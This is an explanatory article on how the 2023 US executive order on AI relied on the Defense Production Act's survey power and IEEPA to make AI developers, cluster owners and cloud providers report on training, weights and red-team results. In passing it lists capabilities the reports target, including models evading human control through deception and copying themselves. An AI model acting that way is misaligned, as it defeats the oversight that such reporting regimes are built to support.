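# How the October 2023 US executive order on AI reused the Defense Production Act and a 2021 order on cloud customers

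## What the 2023 order demanded and why it needed older laws

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence (the 2023 order). Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 actions for over 50 federal bodies. In most of these, the president instructed his own officials to write guidelines, study a risk or hire specialists. Section 4.2, however, reached outside the government. It said that companies building the largest AI models, owners of the largest computing clusters, and US cloud providers with foreign customers would have to report to the government.

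No law on AI imposed such duties or let the president impose them, so Biden relied on two older statutes. The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 in response to the Korean War, lets the president direct, finance and question private industry for national defense. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president regulate transactions with a foreign interest after declaring a national emergency.

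### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but the power is now generally accepted. George Washington issued one of the first when he asked his department heads for a clear account of their affairs. An order like that needs little legal support because department heads already answer to the president.

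A private company does not have to obey an executive order unless the order has the force of law. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that such an order must draw either on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. Few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone. Richards's example of a delegated power is the DPA, which President Donald Trump invoked in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic. A later president can generally revoke an order at will, as Trump did with the 2023 order on 20 January 2025.

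The leading case on these limits is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, a few hours before a national steelworkers' strike was due to begin. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote in the majority opinion, reprinted by FindLaw, that the authority for such a seizure had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that Truman had it from neither. Two statutes, including the DPA, did allow the president to take property under certain conditions. The government conceded that it had not met those conditions, and called the DPA's seizure procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

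Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion than on Black's. Jackson ranked presidential acts by their relation to the will of Congress. A president is strongest when he acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome of a legal challenge is hard to predict. He is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had set out its own methods of seizure and Truman had not used them.

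By citing the DPA and IEEPA, Biden claimed the strongest of these positions. The important legal difference is that he named statutes, whereas Truman invoked his powers in general. Their wording is still similar. Truman acted to assure "the continued availability of steel", and Biden directed the same cabinet officer, the Secretary of Commerce, to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". This may just be the common vocabulary of industrial mobilisation.

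Even when an order cites a statute, a court may find that the statute does not grant the power the order claims. On 20 February 2026, for example, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

### The missing AI statute

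*Artificial Intelligence* (Harris 2023) surveyed the existing federal laws on AI less than three months before Biden signed the order. None of the laws it listed empowered the president to make a private developer report on a model. The broadest, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, set up an office and committees to coordinate federal research. Others governed how agencies buy AI, train their staff in it and keep inventories of their own uses. In the Congress of 2021–22, members introduced at least 75 bills with substantial provisions on AI, and six became law. In the next Congress, they had introduced at least 40 by June 2023, and none had passed.

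A law of that kind seemed possible at the time. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data*, a news report on the signing, described briefings that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was holding to prepare senators to legislate. Legislative aides thought a proposal might emerge by the end of the year. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already proposed a federal oversight body that would require developers to register and could issue licences and collect data on incidents. Their plan would have created the legal authority that Biden had to look for in older laws.

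It did not become law. As of June 2025, no federal statute gave the government broad authority to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In September 2026, in the Senate's last week of business before the midterm elections, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) identified only one AI measure, on household electricity costs, that Congress might plausibly pass.

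Some legislators saw this inaction as a decision. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the 2023 order, one member argued that Congress had "wisely" not authorised the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies, and that Biden had done so anyway by invoking emergency powers. The complaint has political force, but it is incomplete as a legal argument because passing nothing on AI does not repeal or narrow an existing statute. Biden could require reports on AI models without a newer law if the DPA covers them, but had no legal basis for the requirement if it does not.

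### Section 4.2 in outline

Subsection (a) invokes the DPA. Biden cites the Act as a whole rather than a particular section (Federal Register, 2023), but the part that fits is section 705, which includes a power to compel companies to supply information (the survey power). The subsection covers companies that are developing a "dual-use foundation model" or have shown an intent to develop one. The order defines this as a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that determine its outputs), is trained on broad data, is useful in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading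 human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against those uses.

These companies would have to give the government information on three subjects, and keep it up to date:

- their current and planned training of such models, including how they protect the process against sophisticated attackers
- who owns and holds the model weights (the trained parameters themselves), and how they guard them
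- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and any measures taken in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until then, companies had to hand over any results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and the possibility of a model copying itself. According to Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023), the companies targeted included OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Subsection (a) also required anyone, company or not, who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power.

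Subsections (c) to (e) cover infrastructure as a service (IaaS), computing power and storage that customers rent over the internet to run their own software. For these subsections, Biden invoked IEEPA and built on the 2021 cloud order, in which Trump had directed Commerce to make US providers verify their foreign customers. Biden's letter to the Speaker of the House, printed with the order in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), ties these subsections to a continuing national emergency over malicious cyber activity. The letter does not mention the reports under subsection (a), which rest on the Defense Production Act. The law firm Arnold & Porter's client advisory, *Expansive Reporting Requirements on AI Technologies* (2023), divides the duties between the two statutes in the same way.

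| Duty | Who owes it | Legal source | Deadline for the Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on training, model weights and red-team results | Companies developing, or intending to develop, dual-use foundation models | DPA, through 4.2(a)(i) | Require the reports within 90 days |
| Report the existence, location and power of large computing clusters | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses one | DPA, through 4.2(a)(ii) | Require the reports within 90 days |
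| Report foreign customers who train large AI models | US IaaS providers | IEEPA, through 4.2(c)(i) | Propose rules within 90 days |
| Cut off foreign resellers that do not report such training by their own foreign customers | US IaaS providers | IEEPA, through 4.2(c)(ii) | Propose rules within 90 days |
| Ensure that foreign resellers verify their foreign customers' identity | US IaaS providers | IEEPA, through 4.2(d) | Propose rules within 180 days |

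In the last two rows, a foreign reseller is a foreign person who holds a US cloud account and sells the service on to others. Subsection (e) gives the Secretary of Commerce the president's IEEPA powers to carry out (c) and (d), but adds no duty.

Harris and Jaikaran put the order's 90-day deadline at 28 January 2024 and its 180-day deadline at 27 April 2024. By the January date, Commerce had to *require* the reports on models and clusters. For the cloud duties, it only had to *propose* rules. A proposed rule is a draft for public comment and binds no one until the agency makes it final, so cloud providers did not yet have any duties under the order.

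### The compute thresholds

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what a model can do, which a developer cannot know for certain until the model exists. Subsection (b) therefore required Commerce to set technical conditions for which models and clusters to report, and supplied interim figures. (Harris and Jaikaran list 28 January 2024 as the deadline for setting the conditions too, but the order sets none.) The interim figures are thresholds for amounts of computation, which a company can estimate from its plans.

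The order counts individual arithmetic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. It includes both integer operations, which use whole numbers, and floating-point operations, which use numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters to improve its outputs, and a training run is the whole computation that produces the model. In its cloud provisions, the order uses "training run" only for runs large enough to report. A computing cluster is a group of machines connected closely enough to share one job.

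A model met the interim threshold if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of organisms, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. A cluster met the threshold if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Machines could be connected directly or through other machines in the cluster. The leading AI chips of 2023 could each perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the numerical precision common in training, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold.

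The figures for models and for clusters fit together. The time a training run takes is the number of operations it needs, divided by the number the cluster really performs each second:

time = operations needed ÷ (maximum operations per second × utilisation)

A cluster exactly at its threshold, running at its theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to train a model at the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations. No real cluster sustains its maximum, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At an assumed 40% utilisation, the run would take about 29 days, and the same cluster would pass the biological threshold in about 42 minutes.

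A smaller cluster can also perform 10²⁶ operations, only more slowly. One with a tenth of the threshold capacity would need about 289 days at 40% utilisation. Under subsection (b), its owner would not have to report the cluster, but the developer would have to report the model, because the two tests are independent. The interim test for cloud customers in subsection (c) combined them, so a foreign customer's model counted only if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations *and* the customer trained it on a cluster of threshold size. The model from the 289-day run would not have counted, at least until Commerce wrote its own definition.

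Harris and Jaikaran cite researchers' estimates that no one had yet used as many as 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 fell just below that number. The general threshold therefore probably applied to no finished model when Biden signed the order in October 2023. The duty to report *planned* training was important because the threshold mattered for the next generation of models. The drafting is slightly awkward here, since the interim test is worded for a model that "was trained" above the threshold, while the reporting duty begins before training does.

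### A power and a use for it

These numbers, and the questions about red-team tests and model weights, do not come from the DPA or IEEPA. The statutes let the government demand information, but someone still had to give reasons for using that power on AI developers and decide what to ask them.

A government can have a policy without the legal power to carry it out. Truman had a clear policy for the steel mills but no lawful power to carry it out the way he chose. In July 2023 the Biden White House had an AI policy with no legal power behind it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had pledged to develop the technology safely and openly, but could have broken the pledge without violating any statute. Roll Call described the October order as codifying those commitments. The DPA had for decades given presidents a power they could use on many industries, but it contained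 no AI policy, so its availability in 2023 is no evidence that anyone had been keeping it ready for AI.

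## The Defense Production Act's power to question companies

The survey power is one section of a law that Congress wrote mainly to direct production. The DPA originally had seven titles. Congress let four lapse after the Korean War, along with the seizure procedure that Truman had found too cumbersome. Levin (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* that three titles remain. Title I lets the president require businesses to accept certain orders and fill them first, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III lets him fund new productive capacity through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains general provisions, including the Act's definitions, rules for voluntary agreements with industry, the expiry date that Congress has to keep extending, and section 705, which is the source of the survey power.

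Section 705 lets officials require a company to supply information, but not to make, sell or stop anything. The conditions for using this limited power are light. Before acting under Title III, a president generally has to formally determine that a product is essential to the national defense and that industry cannot be expected to provide it in time without help. Section 705 has no comparable precondition and, unlike IEEPA, needs no declared emergency, so officials can use it in peacetime.

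### Section 705, clause by clause

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is section 4555 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It has five subsections, and the first contains nearly all of the power to question companies.

The Act lets the president question "any person", a term it defines elsewhere to include individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations, any other organised group, and state and local governments. The president can question a company even if it is not a defense contractor and has never sold anything to the government.

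The Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A subpoena is a formal legal demand for evidence. "Otherwise" is broad enough to cover a questionnaire with a covering letter, which is how officials normally use the power. The president may also require reports and record-keeping, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony.

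The main limit on this power is that the information must be "necessary or appropriate," in the president's discretion, to enforce or administer the Act and the regulations and orders under it. In this form, the survey power supports the Act's other powers. For example, a president who wants to allocate steel first has to know who has it and who needs it.

In December 2003 Congress added a sentence under which the president's authority "includes" obtaining information for studies of "the capabilities of the United States industrial base to support the national defense". The Commerce Department had been running such studies, and requiring companies to answer, since the mid-1980s. In its 2015 survey regulations (Federal Register, 2015), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated the new sentence as a clarification of a power it already had, and the word "includes" supports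 that reading. Either way, after 2003 BIS no longer had to connect a survey to a planned use of Title I or Title III, because the law expressly made studying the industrial base a sufficient reason.

The same subsection sets two procedural limits. The president must issue regulations ensuring that officials use the power only after a "competent authority" has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry and officials have established that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. These rules prevent aimless or duplicate questions but don't restrict the subjects officials can ask about.

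If someone defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Wilfully failing to do what the section requires is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress last raised the maximum fine in 1992, from $1,000. The fine is trivial for a large company, so the threat of contempt or prison probably matters more.

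The act gives respondents some protection. If a company asks for confidential treatment, or the president deems its information confidential, officials may not publish or disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defense. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to answer. A company can usually supply certified copies of its records and keep the originals where they are. A person under subpoena may have a lawyer and make a record of the testimony.

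### How "national defense" widened

Both the 2003 sentence and the Act as a whole depend on the term "national defense", so its definition limits how far the survey power extends. Congress has widened that definition several times, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021).

In 1953 Congress added construction, military assistance to foreign nations and stockpiling to the Act's definition of "national defense", and in 1970 it added space. These were all close to the ordinary meaning of defense. In 1994, however, Public Law 103-337 extended the definition to emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal law on disaster relief. A programme to prepare civilians for a disaster could now count as national defense without any military element. Congress also put a matching clause in the Stafford Act itself.

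Public Law 108-195, the same 2003 statute that added the sentence on industry studies, also added "critical infrastructure protection and restoration" to the Act's definition of "national defense". Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss or degradation would have a debilitating effect on national security, including economic security and public health or safety. Under the 1953 wording, a study of how telephone companies secure their networks would have needed some link to military production or a similar programme, but after 2003 protecting the networks was a sufficient reason.

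Congress most recently widened the definition of "national defense" in 2009, adding homeland security and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations. It also changed the term "domestic defense industrial base" to "domestic industrial base" and expanded the definition of "critical technology" to include any technology that the president designates as essential to the national defense.

Presidents have relied on this breadth for what Levin calls nondefense uses of the Act. His examples all come under Title I, which uses the same definition. After the hurricanes of 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 priority orders and contracts in about three months, for purposes such as housing and the repair of electrical systems. In 2022 the Biden administration used Title I during a shortage of infant formula. Officials still have to fit what they are doing under one of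 the programmes the definition lists or under "any directly related activity".

### From the president to a survey office

Section 705 gives the power to the president alone. *Executive Order 13603*, which President Barack Obama signed on 16 March 2012 to replace a 1994 order, delegates it to the officials who write questionnaires. *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Covington, calls the order the government's "operating manual" for the DPA. President Trump amended the order in March 2026, but the change concerned energy supplies.

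Section 104(d) of Obama's order requires the Secretary of Commerce to analyse whether the industrial base can support the national defense, and to recommend ways to make particular industries more competitive. Section 802 delegates most of the president's Title VII powers to agency heads for carrying out their duties under the order, and lets them delegate further. Within Commerce, this work falls to the Office of Technology Evaluation in BIS, an agency better known for controlling exports.

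Section 802 mentions the subpoena power specifically for the parts of the order on priorities and on productive capacity, and for one annual report on defense trade. The duty to analyse industries is in a different part, but BIS's regulations still provide for subpoenas to back up its surveys. This is probably sound, since section 802's list is introduced by the words "shall include", which need not mean that the list is complete. The statute's criminal penalty does not depend on a subpoena in any case.

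BIS set out its survey procedures in part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which took effect on 14 August 2015. Much of the text made existing internal practice public. BIS received only two comments on the draft. One commenter thought the DPA might be outdated and unnecessary, and BIS replied that this was for Congress to decide. The other wrote about corporate citizenship and insurance law.

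### An ordinary survey, step by step

The regulations and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement* for a 2011 survey of telecommunications networks show how a typical study proceeds.

1. A federal agency, most often the Defense Department, asks BIS to study an industry or technology.
2. BIS settles the scope and purpose and confirms that it cannot get adequate data elsewhere. Another agency's files do not count if BIS has no access to them. The Census Bureau, for instance, may not release information on specific companies, so BIS can ask those companies for the same facts again.
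3. BIS drafts a questionnaire with advice from government and industry experts and tries it out in the field. The Office of Management and Budget reviews it under the Paperwork Reduction Act. BIS has a general clearance for its surveys, which it renews every three years, so it does not have to publish each questionnaire for comment. If a questionnaire subject to that Act lacks a valid clearance number, nobody has to answer it.
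4. BIS sends the questionnaire to organisations that are likely to have relevant information. These can include universities, non-profit bodies, and suppliers several transactions removed from the final product.
5. Recipients must answer completely and on time. BIS treats an answer as inadequate if it gives totals where the question asked for specifics. A confidentiality agreement with a customer is no excuse, because the legal duty overrides it. BIS can grant exemptions, for example to a business less than a year old or one with no physical presence in the United States, and extensions are generally for two weeks at most. Asking for either does not suspend the deadline.
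6. If a recipient does not comply, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the government can then go to court. Wilful refusal can also lead to prosecution.
7. BIS combines the answers to conceal individual companies' data, and writes a report with findings for the agency that made the request.

The questions are usually about business conditions. According to a BIS notice on the American Economic Association's website, standard topics include employment, supply chains, finances, production, research and export controls, and some surveys include a few non-standard questions to suit the partner agency. By early 2011 the office had done about 42 such assessments in 20 years. Its three surveys in 2010 covered encryption products, NASA's supply chain and health-care infrastructure. In the 2015 rule, BIS described its surveys as "one-time exercises".

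### The telecommunications survey of 2011

The telecommunications survey extended this model further than most. The Defense Department wanted to manage the risks that a globalised market in communications equipment posed to its information and weapons systems. BIS planned to question about 900 companies and estimated that each would need 14 hours to respond, or 12,600 hours in total. At an assumed $35 an hour, the cost to industry would be $441,000.

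The questionnaire, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *National Security Assessment*, was 55 pages long and opened with a warning that the law required a response. Much of it concerned the equipment companies had installed, how they bought and financed it, and how often they replaced it. Later sections covered counterfeit parts, how companies updated software, and security and anomalies in network operations.

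Bloomberg's *Obama Invokes Cold-War Security Powers to Unmask Chinese Telecom Spyware* made the survey public. BIS had sent it in April 2011 to companies including AT&T and Verizon. According to Bloomberg, companies had to describe in detail the foreign-made hardware and software on their networks. They also had to report any "unauthorized electronic hardware" they had found, any undocumented functions in their equipment, and how they tested software updates for safety. An unnamed senior intelligence official said the survey reflected high-level concern that China and other countries might build spying capabilities into the equipment they exported.

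Several companies hesitated to answer. They had learned that the Commerce unit running the survey had been a victim of Chinese hackers in 2006, and a former official told Bloomberg that the department had refused to agree to specific protocols for protecting their data. Two trade groups, the U.S. Telecom Association and CTIA, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 8 June to complain that they did not know how the government would use and share the answers. They also objected to the survey being compulsory, which they saw as a break with the industry's tradition of cooperating voluntarily on national security. The department extended its 10 June deadline.

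Only 89 network operators supplied information, far fewer than the planned 900, according to a summary of the finished study by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also titled *National Security Assessment*. Bloomberg's sources spoke of dozens of recipients, which suggests that BIS had shortened its list before sending anything out. BIS had also intended to publish an aggregated report in August 2011 and to offer respondents a public version, but it instead restricted the report to authorised staff in the Defense Department and designated agencies. The companies had disclosed sensitive details of their networks, and most of the public could read only a one-page summary.

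### The chip request of 2021

Ten years later, Commerce got much of what it wanted from another industry just by threatening to use the survey power. A semiconductor shortage had idled car factories and made consumer electronics scarce. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that the department had tried for months to learn how companies were allocating chips, and that many had refused to hand over business data.

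On 23 September 2021 the Commerce Department asked chip producers, buyers and intermediaries to share information on inventories, demand and deliveries. The White House's *Readout of Biden Administration Convening to Discuss and Address Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) said the request was voluntary and that companies had 45 days to respond. The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, told industry representatives that she might invoke the DPA if they did not respond. She repeated the threat on the day the answers were due, saying "we will if we need to", according to BNN Bloomberg's *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data*.

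She did not need to, because the U.S. Department of Commerce received more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major chip producer. It found that buyers' median demand was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, without a matching increase in supply.

The voluntary method produced incomplete answers. Several large Asian chipmakers, including Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, left out sensitive customer data. In a compulsory survey, BIS could have rejected such answers, and the companies could not have used promises of secrecy to their customers as an excuse. The missing data mattered because Raimondo was looking for hoarding, which is hard to find without knowing who bought what.

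The episode also shows how far the idea of a defense survey had moved from weapons, since Raimondo was ready to use the DPA to investigate a shortage that was hurting carmakers and electronics firms. She was still Commerce Secretary in October 2023, when Biden ordered her department to collect reports on AI.

### What was new about the AI reports

| | Telecommunications survey, 2011 | Chip request, 2021 | Reports under the 2023 order |
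|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Compulsory | Voluntary, under threat of compulsion | Compulsory |
| Frequency | Once | Once | Continuing |
| Who answers | Network operators and other firms that BIS selected | Producers, buyers and intermediaries | Developers and cluster owners, mainly those above a compute threshold |
| Main subjects | Equipment, purchasing, network security | Inventories, demand, deliveries | Training, model weights, red-team results, computing clusters |

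The AI reports had more in common with the telecommunications survey than with the chip request. In both cases the government compelled commercial companies to disclose closely guarded information for security reasons. Asking an AI developer how it protects its model weights is similar to asking a telephone company how it protects its network. The 2011 survey also included questions about testing, though these concerned checking software updates for someone else's spyware. BIS had therefore done more than count factories and suppliers before 2023.

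Requiring red-team results was a bigger departure from past practice. In 2011 the companies were possible victims, and BIS wanted to know whether a supplier had tampered with what they bought. The 2023 order required developers to report dangers in their own products. Results showing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon are also less directly connected to the capabilities of the industrial base than a chip company's inventory figures, which show how much it can supply.

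BIS also had little experience of continuing reports under this power. It usually ran one-time surveys, although the statute did not limit it to them, since section 705 mentions reports and record-keeping. But the procedure in part 702, with its individually tailored questionnaires and letters to chosen recipients, suited one-time studies better than the ongoing updates that the 2023 order required.

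In an ordinary survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to know about an industry, and a single company's answer matters mainly as part of a total. On its page for respondents to recent surveys, BIS says it understands that any forecasts are speculative and wants them only "for aggregate, statistical purposes". Under the 2023 order, however, officials needed information about particular models. If one failed a safety test, for example, they would need to know which one. So few companies were working near the 10²⁶ threshold that an average of their answers would also have been close to useless.

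## From industrial surveys to reports on AI models

Subsection 4.2(a) of the 2023 order cites the Defense Production Act as a whole without naming section 705, so Commerce had to decide which power in the Act to use and by what procedure. It chose the survey power and assigned the work to BIS, which sent selected companies a questionnaire in January 2024 and proposed a standing rule that September.

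### What companies had to report

The text that the White House sent to Congress asks for different facts at different stages of a model's development.

| Subject | What the government was to receive | When there is first something to report |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Current and planned work on dual-use foundation models, and the physical and cyber security of the training process | When a company forms a plan |
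| Model weights | Who owns them, who possesses them, and the physical and cyber measures that protect them | During training, once the weights are worth stealing |
| Red-team tests | Results, and what the company did in response | When a model is complete enough to test |
| Computing clusters | Any acquisition, development or possession of a large cluster, with its location and total computing power | When someone starts to buy or build one |

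The order separates owning a model's weights from possessing them because a developer may own weights that are stored on a cloud company's servers. A thief needs access only to those servers to steal the weights.

The red-team clause did not clearly require a company to test anything. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written its guidance, a company had to report the results of any testing it "has conducted" on the listed dangers, so one that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon had no result to report.

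The order's reporting duty for AI developers applies only to "companies", a word it does not define, while its duty for computing clusters also covers individuals and other organisations. BIS later proposed to define a company as any organised group of persons, which could include a university or a research centre.

### Safety as a question of supply

The DPA is mostly about whether the country can get enough of what it needs. The order's stated aim for subsection (a) is the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which includes safety in the description of the product. On this view, a model nobody can trust leaves a gap in supply, as a batch of brittle steel would.

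BIS explained the argument in the preamble to its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI to improve their products' manoeuvrability and accuracy. Makers of satellites and radar used it to capture signals and remove noise, and cybersecurity firms used it to detect attacks faster. BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve all of these products further. It concluded that American defense suppliers would need these models too, because other countries were trying to build them into their own defenses.

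BIS therefore concluded that the government had to know how many companies were developing these models, or had the hardware to do so, in case it needed to stimulate production. Officials also needed test results, because the armed forces can't use an unpredictable model where an accident could kill someone, and information about cybersecurity, because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that a weapon depended on. A careful buyer might ask a supplier for the same information.

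BIS's last reason was to prepare the industrial base for the possibility that foreign adversaries or non-state actors would use the models, for example to develop weapons. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen may be reliable for a military customer, so the questions a buyer would ask would not reveal the danger. BIS connected this danger to supply by explaining that companies' answers would show whether the government should invest in the industrial base to counteract it. This connection to supply is looser than in BIS's other reasons, and the order's questions about biological weapons and self-replication depend on it more than on anything else in the preamble.

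### "Any model" above the threshold

The interim thresholds in subsection (b) do not match the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Subsection (a) is about models that are large, broadly useful and good at dangerous tasks. But until Commerce set its own technical conditions, subsection (b) required compliance for "any model" trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. Read literally, this covers a model that can only forecast the weather, if its training used enough computation.

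One can also read subsection (b) as requiring a model to meet both the definition and the threshold. This reading makes better sense of the order as a whole but departs from the wording of the interim clause. For general models the difference hardly mattered in 2023, because a developer willing to pay for 10²⁶ operations would almost certainly be building a large, versatile model.

It mattered more in biology, where the threshold was 10²³. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each unit of training data:

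operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of data

By this estimate, a biological model with 5 billion parameters would reach 10²³ operations after about 3.3 trillion units of data and fall under the interim clause, although the definition calls for at least tens of billions of parameters. Conversely, a general model with 50 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion units, needs about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the general threshold. Its developer would not have to report it under the interim test, however well it performed at dangerous tasks. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, pointed out in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024) that a model does not have to pass a compute threshold to be potentially dangerous.

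The mismatch remained in BIS's draft rule. According to the preamble, BIS intended the duties for dual-use foundation models that met its technical conditions. But the regulation itself requires companies to notify BIS of "any AI model training run" above 10²⁶ operations. The definition of a dual-use foundation model matters only afterwards, in the list of topics for BIS's questions. A company training an enormous weather model would probably have had to notify BIS, and could then have answered that most of the questions did not apply.

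### The survey of January 2024

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the survey at Stanford University's Hoover Institution on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. She said her department was using the DPA to make companies report "every time they train a new large language model" and hand over the safety data. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, she did not say when the requirement would take effect or what the government might do with the information. BIS issued the survey that day but did not disclose the date publicly until the September notice.

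The following Monday, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that agencies had completed all of the order's 90-day actions. Commerce had used the DPA to "compel" developers of the most powerful systems to report, and the same companies had to report large computing clusters. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, went further in an interview for *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). He said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies "need to meet that bar".

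A survey could not enforce such a bar. Officials could learn from it what a company had found in its own tests, but they had no common standard yet for judging the findings. Boak reported that the companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not have to perform them in the same way. Two companies could therefore both report that they had tested for help with biological weapons after running quite different tests. The order gave NIST until 26 July to write its guidance on testing, and some people working with NIST thought it lacked the money or expertise to do this well.

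Raimondo's "every time" also described a continuing duty, which a single questionnaire cannot create. The order had asked for information "on an ongoing basis", but in September BIS called the exercise a "pilot survey". It proposed that companies that had already answered should report any additions, updates or changes since then, which suggests that it had not been collecting updates in the meantime.

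The survey also applied to fewer people than the order did. BIS sent it to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Under the existing regulations, only a person who receives a survey has to answer it, so a developer that BIS had overlooked did not have to report. Apparently, the owner of a large cluster who trained no models did not have to report either, although subsection (a) covers anyone who possesses such a cluster.

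Very little is known about the companies' answers. BIS's September notice refers to the information it collected but does not give the number of companies that responded, their names or any results. This secrecy is expected under section 705, since BIS treats all survey submissions as confidential. In a Freedom of Information Act request titled *AI disclosures*, Holmes (2024) asked NIST for whatever Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others had filed under section 4.2. NIST replied, but the request's public page contains no company filings. Holmes may have asked the wrong agency, since BIS ran the survey.

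Some people who worried about advanced AI thought the requirement was modest. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called it proportionate, given that the companies' own chief executives were warning of superintelligence within a couple of years. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, called it an important step but wanted much more and hoped Congress would act.

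### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS announced its proposed rule on 9 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. The rule would have added a new section, 702.7, to the survey regulations in part 702. The section's title, "Special requirements for on-going reporting", reflects how the duties differed from those in the rest of the part. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez instead emphasised continuity, saying the reports would build on the agency's "long history" of industrial surveys.

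By using part 702, BIS could apply its existing confidentiality rules to the new reports. It also planned to collect them under the general paperwork clearance it already held for industrial surveys. In an ordinary survey BIS finds the companies and writes to them, but under section 702.7 a company would have had to recognise that the rule applied to it and write to BIS first.

The duty applied to any "covered U.S. person", which meant a citizen or permanent resident, an organisation formed under US law (including its foreign branches), or anyone located in the United States. Such a person had to email BIS if they were carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do either within six months. Notifications were due every quarter, on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, so a plan would normally appear in two successive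 notifications before work began.

The notification could be short because BIS would follow up with questions on training, security, ownership of the weights and red-team results. It could add others about safety, reliability or risks to national security. The company had 30 calendar days to answer. It then had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification, unless BIS granted more time. A company with nothing new to report still had to confirm this by email every quarter, until it had done so seven times in a row.

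The draft also fixed some problems in the order's thresholds. It covered training runs that a company was conducting or planning, as well as models already trained. BIS specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Training consists largely of this step, so a company that counted it as one operation could have nearly halved its total.

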